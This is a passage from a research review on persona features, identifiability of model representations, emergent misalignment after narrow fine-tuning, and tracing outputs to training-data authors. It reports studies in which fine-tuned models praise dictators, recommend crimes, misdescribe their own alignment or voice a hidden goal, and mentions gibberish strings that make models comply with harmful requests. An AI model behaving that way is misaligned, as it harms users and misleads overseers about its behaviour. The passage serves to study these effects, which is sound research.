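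Another network was trained on text that Gemma wrote without any hidden source, and its activations still allowed better guesses than chance. Jerpelea's explanation is that the eight changes correspond to features that ordinary text already has. A probe can therefore detect a source that produced none of the network's training text. For example, a probe for sailors might work fairly well on a network trained on nothing by sailors, as long as the training text included other people's writing about ships.

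The arrangement of the eight states inside the network was more specific to its training text. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and looked for a ring among the eight averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted best and accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. In the other two networks, the true order fitted no better than a typical one. So an investigator may learn more about a source from how its states are arranged than from how accurately a probe classifies them.

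### What could single out a set of authors

A network might organise its memory in a way that favours one decomposition over others, for example by storing different hidden variables in separate groups of dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), using five hidden processes running at the same time. Each token was one of 432 symbols that encoded the outputs of all five processes, and nothing in the training data showed that the symbols had parts.

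Each of the five processes needs two numbers to describe its state. A network that tracks the processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination of their states needs $3^5-1=242$. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular two-dimensional subspaces. Larger transformers with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

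The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate. The networks still settled first on about ten dimensions. With a lot of noise, they gradually used more as training continued. This suggests that networks are biased toward representing the parts separately, even when they lose some accuracy by doing so.

The five processes all operate at once, like the topic, tone and language of a text, whereas authors are alternatives because only one of them wrote the text. If the preference extends to human writing, it would favour attributes of authors over individual authors. Ten independent attributes with four possible values each can describe $4^{10}$ kinds of writer, about a million, but a network that tracks the attributes separately needs only 30 dimensions. It could imitate a cheerful Scottish engineer without storing anything about a particular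 one. The sentiment unit in the network trained on Amazon reviews is consistent with this, but the rest is an extrapolation from very small networks.

Activations might instead form clusters, one for each author. In a mixture where one author writes the whole text, clusters should form as evidence accumulates over the text. The alternator's weight then approaches 0 or 1, whereas the blended authors' weights approach 1/4 or 3/4. This is a reason to prefer the alternator and the coin to the blends, but it doesn't rule out the fussy coin. It is also not new evidence, since long samples of the network's text would show the same separation. Clusters could just as well correspond to subjects or registers as to people.

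Separate working parts would be better evidence. The mixtures that Gururangan and colleagues built use a separate network for each cluster of documents, so an investigator can remove one network and see which texts the system then predicts badly. The equivalent inside a single network would be a part whose removal takes away one author's style and leaves the others intact.

Andreas's intervention moved the network's memory to a state typical of A-type articles. The same method could move the memory to a point between the alternator and the coin, where the network would imitate one of the blended authors. Steering a network towards an author therefore shows that it can reach the corresponding state, but it doesn't establish that the author is one of the network's parts. Researchers also associate directions in large models with personas, and the same question arises about whether those personas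 are parts of the model.

### Networks with the same predictions

Suppose that an investigator did find such a structure in one network. Another network with the same predictions might not have it. *All or None* shows how much two such networks can differ in their final layer, where a language model turns the text so far, $x$, into a vector $f(x)$. Each possible next token $y$ has a vector $g(y)$, and the probability of that token is proportional to

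$$\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)$$

Only the inner products of the two vectors affect the predictions. If we double the first coordinate of every $f(x)$ and halve the first coordinate of every $g(y)$, the predictions stay the same. The part of a text's vector that is perpendicular to all the differences between token vectors can also be anything, because it doesn't affect the predictions. The paper proves that once we discard the parts that don't affect predictions, the final vectors of two networks with the same predictions are always linear transformations of each other.

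Some properties therefore hold in all networks with the same predictions or in none of them. For example, a linear probe may be able to calculate from a text's vector how a network would answer if we added the question "Is the text written in English?" If a probe can do this in one network, and the relevant information lies in the part of the vector that affects predictions, then a probe can do it in every network with the same predictions.

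The question could also be whether a doctor wrote the text, but the theorem is about the answer the network would give, which may be wrong. The theorem doesn't guarantee that other networks contain the kind of extra information that Laubrock's probes found. It also doesn't cover earlier layers, which may hold information that the last layer drops.

Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have very different representations even when their predictions differ only a tiny amount on average. In their construction, both models give almost all the probability to the same token in each context but arrange their vectors differently. As the models become more certain, the average difference between their predictions shrinks towards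 zero, while their representations stay just as different. Some image classifiers the researchers trained also had similar accuracy but quite different representations.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter measure of the difference between two models, based on the logarithms of their probabilities. A small difference on this measure does guarantee similar representations. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the effect on ordinary loss is negligible, but the logarithms are far apart. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer on this measure and to have more similar representations. The representations of large language models may therefore be more alike than they would be in the worst case.

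### Whether authors would count as concepts

*I Predict Therefore I Am* makes a stronger claim about what next-token prediction recovers. It assumes that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate the text. Under certain conditions, the network's final vector is then approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' weights:

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

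Here $c_i$ are the possible combinations of concepts, and $A$ and $b$ are a matrix and a vector, both fixed. The program that predicts the alternator and the coin by counting alternations illustrates why logarithms are natural here. Until a token repeats, the program's count is exactly the base-2 logarithm of the odds in favour of the alternator.

The logarithms could in principle help to choose between decompositions. The blended authors' weights are linear functions of the original weights, but their logarithms aren't linear functions of the original logarithms. A result of this kind might therefore rule out blends if authors met the conditions.

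| Condition on concepts | What it would mean for authors | Would authors meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Given the concept, the next token doesn't depend on the text so far | Each author chooses the next word without regard to the previous ones | No |
| The text and the next token together almost determine the concept | Almost any passage reveals who wrote it | Rarely |
| One token on its own barely changes the concepts' weights | A single word is weak evidence of who wrote it | Usually |
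| In a given context, the choice of next token barely changes the concepts' weights | No continuation greatly favours or rules out an author | Not always |

The token vectors must also point in enough different directions (the diversity condition). This depends on the network rather than on the authors, and large networks probably satisfy it.

Even the alternator fails the first condition. We could meet the condition by including in the "concept" everything in the text so far that affects what comes next. But the concept would then be close to the predictive state, and many different people could share it.

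The second condition fails for short or ordinary passages, such as "Thanks, see you on Monday", because nobody can tell who wrote them. It holds exactly if the text and the next token leave no doubt about the concept. The theorem needs the last two conditions in the table only when some doubt remains. The last one fails when a single token is decisive, as when a repeated token rules out the alternator.

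Broad concepts such as language and sentiment are better candidates. A page of French is recognisably French whoever wrote it, and most reviews make clear whether the customer was pleased. *I Predict Therefore I Am* reports results consistent with the theorem for human-interpretable concepts in the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families.

There would also be too many individual authors to recover their weights from the network's vector alone. The matrix $A$ has one column for each possible concept and one row for each dimension of the vector. With a million authors and a few thousand dimensions, many different sets of author weights could produce the same vector. Even if authors met every condition, an investigator would need further assumptions to recover all their weights, such as that only a few authors have appreciable weight at a time.

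## Persona features and fine-tuning in large models

Researchers who look for personas inside a large model usually begin with a trait they have chosen themselves. Suppose the trait is formality. They write pairs of prompts that differ in it, such as a request for a professional email about the quarter's results and a request for a text to a friend about the same quarter. They record the model's activations $h$ at one layer and average the differences over $n$ pairs:

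$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i^+)-h(x_i^-)\big]$$

A steering vector for formality is a direction $v$ in the space of activations. To test it, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes and check whether the text becomes more formal.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

A direction that represents a character trait is called a persona vector. Runjin Chen and colleagues found persona vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors to a model's activations brings out the trait, and prompts or training examples that encourage the trait move the activations along the vector. The vector for "evil" describes a trait that many people share, and it breaks down into more specific features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

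Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started from characters instead. They had three models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. After discarding answers that didn't take on the role, they averaged the activations to get a vector for each role and looked for the main axes along which these vectors vary. The axis with the most variation was nearly the same in all three models. Ghosts and bards lie towards one end, and consultants and reviewers towards the other. The model's ordinary Assistant lies almost at the consultants' extreme.

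Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average activations over the roles. When Qwen 3 32B plays a debugger and is asked its name, it normally answers that it is Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it gave its name as C-17 and produced a prayer to a god of code.

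The axis comes partly from training before fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues took it from two fine-tuned models and added it to the corresponding base models as they continued openings such as "My job is to". This made the speakers in the continuations more often therapists and consultants, and less often people with a religious purpose. The result is fairly good evidence that the Assistant is based partly on helpful humans in the training text. But the person saying "My job is to" may be a character in a story, so the axis need not describe the text's author.

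When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles, they found a similar main axis, running from flippant and bitter to calm and methodical. An investigator could describe the same activations in terms of characters or traits, and the analysis doesn't favour either description.

### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features without choosing a trait in advance. This network learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million, of which 64 can be active at any token. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and steered the original model with each one. Ten of these features most strongly controlled whether the model gave malicious answers.

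Steering GPT-4o toward the most powerful feature, named the "toxic persona", made it answer like a comically evil character. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed malicious answers. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as a transcript of captured German airmen joking about their attacks and a news report about an award for sexist remarks. The journalist who wrote that report did not make the remarks, so the feature responds to the people quoted rather than the author.

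| Direction | Where it is active, or what it produces | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector for "evil" | Manipulation, insults, conspiracy theories | Trait |
| "Toxic persona" feature | Quotations from morally questionable people | Type of character |
| "Sarcastic advice" feature | Long passages of satirical bad advice | Tone of an author |
| Assistant axis | Consultants at one end, ghosts and bards at the other | Scale of roles |

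The sarcastic-advice feature, another of the ten, comes closest to describing an author because it stays active over long stretches of a document written in one voice. But many satirists share that tone, and they don't believe the advice they give. None of these directions identifies an individual writer.

### Different vectors that steer alike

Successful steering also doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation of the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument. Let $o$ be the model's outputs before it turns them into probabilities, and let the matrix $J$ describe how they respond to small changes in the activations. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations then gives

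$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

If $v_0$ is a direction with $Jv_0=0$, then $J(v+v_0)=Jv$, so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. These directions form the null space of $J$. For example, if there are three activations and the outputs depend only on the first two, the steering vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) have the same effect.

The argument holds only approximately and for small changes, and it needs a direction that has no effect on the outputs, whatever the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that there are many such directions because the activations they recorded in Llama 3.1 8B varied along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But changing the activations along a dimension where they rarely vary could still affect the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect.

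They also ran an experiment in which they steered Llama and a small Qwen model for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, using $v$ alone and $v$ plus a random direction perpendicular to it. Classifiers scored the texts for each trait. The average scores differed between the two conditions by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. The equivalence was less clear in some other tests. With one set of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

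Adding a random direction shifted the outputs 54% to 105% as much as steering had, so the random directions weren't in the null space. The two versions of the model would therefore write different texts, though about equally formal ones.

This result is also compatible with the model using exactly one direction for formality. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so adding it would hardly change the activations along the formality direction. The experiment shows that many vectors can push the model towards formality, but not how many directions the model uses to represent it.

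Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that steering remains useful for controlling a model. It can also show that a chosen direction affects behaviour more than random directions do.

### Why fine-tuning might reveal the components

A prompt is the beginning of one document, and every decomposition of the same document distribution gives the same probabilities for the rest of that document. Fine-tuning can change what the model writes in a new document, and different decompositions can give different predictions of that change. To derive these predictions, we have to assume that fine-tuning changes only the components' weights.

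Suppose a model of Corielli's alternator and coin, with texts four tokens long, is fine-tuned on the single text 0101. If only the component weights can change, maximizing the probability of 0101 puts all the weight on the component most likely to produce it. In the original decomposition, this is the alternator, which produces 1010 as often as 0101. The model would then produce 1010 half the time, even though it wasn't in the fine-tuning data.

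| Authors | Probability of 1010 after training on 0101 | Probability of 0101 after training on 0011 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternator, coin | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Mostly alternator, mostly coin | 25/64 | 11/64 |
| Alternator, fussy coin | 1/2 | 0 |
| One writer for each text | 0 | 0 |
| One author of everything | 9/32 | 9/32 |

All five decompositions made identical predictions before fine-tuning, and each now gives a different pair of numbers. Even the fussy coin, which long samples couldn't separate from the ordinary one, makes a different prediction after training on 0011. If the assumption holds, the behaviour that training settles on reveals a component. (With varied examples, it could also settle on a mixture of several.)

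The assumption may not hold. Real fine-tuning adjusts a network's parameters, and with enough training on 0101 almost any network would write only 0101. The other changes that occur during training are more informative, but they depend on the network as well as on its predictions, so two networks with the same document distribution could respond differently to the same examples. Fine-tuning can therefore provide evidence that the distribution doesn't contain, but the evidence is about how a particular network generalises.

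### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the Assistant supplied insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the requests in the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

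The persona selection model explains the first result as a shift of weight towards malicious personas. Writing insecure code for a security class isn't a sign of malice, so it should not cause this shift. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s. Nineteenth-century authors wrote like that, but few people do today.

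The bird example is the better evidence about authors, because the old names and the number of states are connected mainly through when people wrote. A mixture with one writer per text would predict no such connection. But the result doesn't identify a particular Victorian writer, or even require Victorians to be a separate component. The network could equally have a general representation of period that it combines with other attributes.

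Wang and colleagues found that the effect extends well beyond code. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries much less information than a written example, so it could more easily select a malicious character that the model can already imitate than specify a whole new one.

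The effect is also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned model's rate of malicious answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. We would expect this if the helpful Assistant had lost weight in the mixture but was otherwise intact. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the coding habit was at least partly separate from the malicious persona.

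### Removing and adding a persona subspace

In July 2026, Nadaf tested whether such a persona exists before the harmful training and causes the broad change. Nadaf started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned as an assistant, and gave it the same answers twice, once after a description of a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Because each answer was worded identically both times, differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker.

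Nadaf did this in four subject areas, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces overlap by about 0.0008. The shared part was mostly distinct from directions for writing style and topic.

Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The rate was 0.0% when Nadaf removed the activations' component in the shared subspace throughout training, and 27.5% when the removed subspace was a random one of the same size. Nadaf also added the subspace's direction to the original model, without any harmful training. Increasing the dose raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while a random vector had no effect.

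Nadaf interprets the subspace as an "author latent", a compressed representation of who is writing that the model uses on every topic. Bad advice in one area is then evidence about the author, and the updated representation of the author changes the model's output in other areas. Alternatively, broad misalignment could be a by-product of optimisation, if some parameter changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect everything else. The removal and injection results favour the first explanation, since the relevant directions existed before the harmful training.

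But the model without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow lesson. It scored 0 for giving the bad advice it was trained on, compared with 0.90 for ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the subspace may have stopped the model from representing a reckless adviser of any kind, leaving nothing to generalise. Nadaf notes this problem, and also that the two outcomes aren't independent because they come from the same alignment scores.

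The claim that these directions represent an author is also an interpretation. Nadaf obtained them by contrasting reckless and cautious speakers, so the experiment itself supports the claim that they represent a speaker's trait. It does not show that the trait comes from human authors in the pre-training text, because Nadaf did not examine the base model.

The security-course comparison is central to the idea that training conveys an author's intentions, but its result was weak in this model. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning on the same code presented as educational gave 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original result. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, which moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose.

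### Documents by humans and answers by models

If fine-tuning shifts weight towards malicious authors, training on documents by such authors should have the same effect as training on bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested a similar prediction in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They first found features that caused misaligned answers when steered in four open-weight models. Steering one of these, which activates on requests for an "evil" assistant, raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 62%, while steering random features had almost no effect.

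They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated these features. Many were about villains, domination or abuse, and a large share came from opinion blogs and fan pages. For three features, they used the documents to make 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. In one version, the answer was the human text with only web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o mini wrote an entirely new question and answer inspired by the document.

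The table gives the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate they tried.

| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human documents that activate the feature | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| Synthetic pairs based on the same documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

The human documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, so even their small effect isn't clear evidence of misalignment. The third row shows that the synthetic format accounts for only part of the effect. The subject matter also contributed, but only when it was presented in a suitable form.

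Training on the raw documents increased the activity of 21 of the 23 features examined, but the model's answers did not become reliably misaligned. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that such a feature measures the weight of a malicious author in the model's mixture.

One way to reconcile the result with reweighting is to distinguish authors from characters. A person who writes a fan page about a villain is a fan, so training on the page should give more weight to fans. On this reading, the features select documents by their characters, not their authors. Vetter and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of the Assistant, and that synthetic answers are an efficient way to specify which persona. Human-written questions and answers on the same subjects would help show whether the format or the wording matters.

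Wang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human data, including vulnerable functions from real code and people's incorrect answers to mathematics problems. Afterwards, the toxic-persona feature was barely active, and misalignment was below 1% in models that remained coherent. This is consistent with the persona selection model, because people who write vulnerable code or get mathematics problems wrong have usually just made a mistake.

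Another explanation is that unfamiliar wording disrupts a fine-tuned model. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make minimal changes to the human answers, training on the edited answers caused less incoherence and less misalignment. Most demonstrations of emergent misalignment from training examples use text that a language model wrote. If those examples reveal an author, the most literal candidate is a model told to give bad advice.

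### Whether fine-tuning changes only the weights

If fine-tuning only reweights a model's characters, a prompt that clearly specifies another character should still produce that character as before. Costa and Vicente (2026) tested this with questionnaires in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They gave models 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and had each persona rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each.

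The share of GPT-4o's ratings that were a 0 or a 5 rose from 19% before fine-tuning to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The characters' answers also became less consistent. Across four model families, a measure of their repeatability fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

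Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent and distinguish personas. Reweighting could account for some of their results. If a malicious persona has gained enough weight, a one-line description of a tour guide may not displace it completely, and the answers could switch between the two. But when the original models played toxic characters, they rated caring and fairness low, whereas most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. Selecting one of those toxic characters therefore wouldn't reproduce the change.

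The secure-code result is the more serious problem for the assumption, because harmless training also changed how the models played other characters. Fine-tuning therefore seems to alter the components as well as their weights. The evidence from activations is weaker. Costa and Vicente found that in Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas varied along fewer effective dimensions after insecure-code training. In the final layer, the drop was 7 percentage points larger than after secure-code training, but averaged over all layers it was only half a point larger.

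If training settled on a single malicious persona, that persona should also describe itself consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The table compares each model's choice with the share of questions on which at least one of its ten answers was harmful.

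| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Gave a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The insecure-code model also chose its own harmful answers over an alternative only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. A preliminary analysis of activations found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment, which suggests that training can change one without the other.

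A persona can still explain why a model denies being evil, since a dishonest person may well claim to be good. But if both an openly evil model and one that denies being evil count as examples of persona selection, the theory needs to predict which kind of data produces which. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the theory also doesn't predict how coherent the resulting persona should be.

Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets produced different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of steering with any single feature. Three of the features that Vetter and colleagues steered in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of bad character, including a megalomaniac who wanted everyone to worship him. These results fit a changing combination of traits better than a switch to one hidden author.

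### Evidence that may be easier to find

Behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train also supports the persona selection model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending business, promised to deliver goods in person while wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI.

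The first two cases look like imitation of humans, and the third like imitation of a machine that humans invented. The people who wrote about that machine presumably did not share its goal. Marks and colleagues also report that features for chatbots and video-game characters are often active when the Assistant speaks.

Other behaviour fits the theory less well. In Claude Haiku 4.5's private reasoning, 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, but its reply first called the sum incorrect and then corrected this. Certain strings of near-gibberish can also make models comply with harmful requests, though no ordinary character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network portraying its character badly. This is plausible, but if we can always explain strange behaviour this way, very little behaviour could count against the theory.

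Studies of activations may overestimate the support for persona selection. Features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it develops during fine-tuning. If so, researchers would find mostly reused features, whatever their real share.

The methods described above make this a practical problem. Wang and colleagues trained their feature dictionary on the base model, so it would have no entry for a feature created by fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify only changes in existing features. Nadaf deliberately extracted the persona subspace before the harmful training. Such studies can establish that an existing feature affects the outcome, but they can't measure how much of the change comes from new features.

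One of Nadaf's measurements suggests that the remainder could be large. Removing the subspace from a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on features that fine-tuning created, or the removal may have been too weak at that stage. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both recommend trying crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary from the models before and after fine-tuning, so they might also detect new features.

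## Tracing a model's output to the people who wrote its training text

Two training corpora could contain exactly the same football posts, half ending in "City" and half in "United", but have different authors. In the first corpus, a City fan wrote the "City" posts and a United fan wrote the rest, while in the second, a single undecided person wrote everything. Networks trained on the two corpora in the same way would be identical. If we deleted the City fan's posts from the first corpus and trained again, the model would predict "United" every time, but the second corpus has no City fan whose posts we could delete.

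One way to ask which humans are behind an output is to ask whose writing, if we removed it from the training data, would change that output. This is a causal question about who wrote the training text, not about the mixture's components. It can have an answer even when the mixture has no unique decomposition, because every document has a writer and we could run training again without that writer's documents. But answering it requires the corpus and a record of who wrote what, since the model's predictions don't contain the answer.

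### What we remove and what replaces it

Suppose a corpus contains 100 posts that begin "The best football team in Manchester is". Ann ended 40 of them with "City", Cara ended 20 with "City", and Ben ended 40 with "United". A model that reproduces these proportions gives "City" a probability of 0.6.

| Change to the corpus | Probability of "City" after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Delete Ann's posts | 0.33 |
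| Delete Cara's posts | 0.50 |
| Delete Ann's and Cara's posts | 0 |
| Replace Ann's posts with 40 by evenly divided writers | 0.40 |
| Replace Ann's posts with 40 by another City fan | 0.60 |

Deleting Ann's posts lowers the probability by 0.27, but replacing them with another City fan's posts doesn't change it at all. Deleting Cara's posts lowers it by 0.10, but deleting both Ann's and Cara's lowers it by 0.60, which is more than the sum of the two separate effects. If a thousand people have written that Paris is in France, deleting any one person's text will change almost nothing, even though deleting all of it might leave the model unable to state the fact.

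*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the corpus as separate counterfactuals, and warns against using an estimate of one as an estimate of another. It defines the effect of removal over the randomness of training, because two runs on the same data can give different models.

We also have to decide what counts as a person's writing. If we deleted Shakespeare's plays, the corpus would still contain the speeches that critics quote and the parodies that students write. Deleting those too would remove other people's work.

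### Estimating the effect without retraining

The direct way to measure a writer's effect on a model's output is to delete the writer's documents, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every writer takes far too much computation with a large model, so researchers usually estimate the result. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains and tests influence functions, which are among the most widely studied methods of training-data attribution.

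The method starts from the trained model. It estimates how the parameters would shift if one training document $z$ counted slightly less, and then how that shift would change the loss on the output $z'$ that we want to explain. (The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a text.) The combined formula is

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

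The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss on a text changes with each parameter, and the Hessian $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Dividing $\mathcal I$ by the number of training documents estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if we deleted $z$.

The football model needs only one parameter, the log-odds of "City". When the probability of "City" is 0.6, the gradient for a "City" post is −0.4 and the curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The influence of one "City" post on the output "City" is (−0.4)(−0.4)/0.24 = 0.667. Deleting one post out of 100 should therefore raise the loss by 0.0067, which is close to the true increase of 0.0068. The method is much less accurate in this example for a prolific author like Ann. The estimates for her 40 posts add up to 0.27, but deleting them all raises the loss by 0.59.

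The formula is also inexact for real networks because it assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. Inverting the Hessian of a large model is impractical, and Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid inverting the full Hessian. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly, TrackStar estimates it from correlations among compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it from the network's linear layers.

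In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model to make a generated text more likely, and separately to make it less likely, and measure how the loss on each training sample changes. They intend the method to trace style, which an investigator of authorship would need, as well as facts.

A simpler approach is to search the corpus for matching passages. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with the output and gives rare words more weight. A match proves that someone wrote something similar, but the model might have produced the same output without training on that passage.

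### How accurate the estimates are

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that show a grammatical pattern or mention both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. They checked whether influence functions ranked these sentences highly. With the best method, the relevant sentences filled up to 86% of the top ten places for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for another, on which BM25, a keyword-search method, scored 100%. For facts, the best method reached at most 35%.

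Larger models have similar problems. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues point out in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) that the training corpora of the leading commercial models are inaccessible, so outsiders can't repeat such tests on them.

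Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated the causes of these errors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. With the same change, the score of a method related to K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

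The methods did poorly partly because they averaged over whole documents, although only a few tokens in each one contained the fact. Using only the highest-scoring tokens and a different loss function raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is encouraging for tracing invented facts, but an opinion or a turn of phrase may not be confined to a few identifiable tokens.

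The rankings contain some causal information. *DATE-LM*, a 2025 benchmark, includes training examples with planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". In its tests, removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and retraining the model made it repeat the errors less often. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues removed the 60,000 sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that ranked highest for a grammatical pattern but did not contain it. They report that this reduced accuracy on the pattern more than removing the same number of random sentences.

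Other results are less favourable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. Vetter and colleagues also got unreliable results from fine-tuning on "evil" documents.

### Few writers or many

Outputs probably differ in how many writers they depend on, and toxic language seems to depend on a great many. Matlin and colleagues review an experiment with a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Penalising a selected 2% or so of tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The influence was therefore concentrated in short passages scattered across many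 documents.

Even a simple fact can draw support from many sentences in the training text. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the facts they tested. They retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and without many that mentioned only one. The new model lost 261 of those facts. It may have kept some of the others because relevant sentences slipped through the filter, and it may have guessed some from general patterns. In the original model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names.

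On a narrow subject, a few people may have a measurable effect. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group of volunteers who had made 125 edits about animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia pages. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They estimated the effect of removing each passage with a method that traces influence back through the whole training run. In each of five training runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the group. For other questions about the same organisations and people, four to six of the ten did, about what would be expected by chance.

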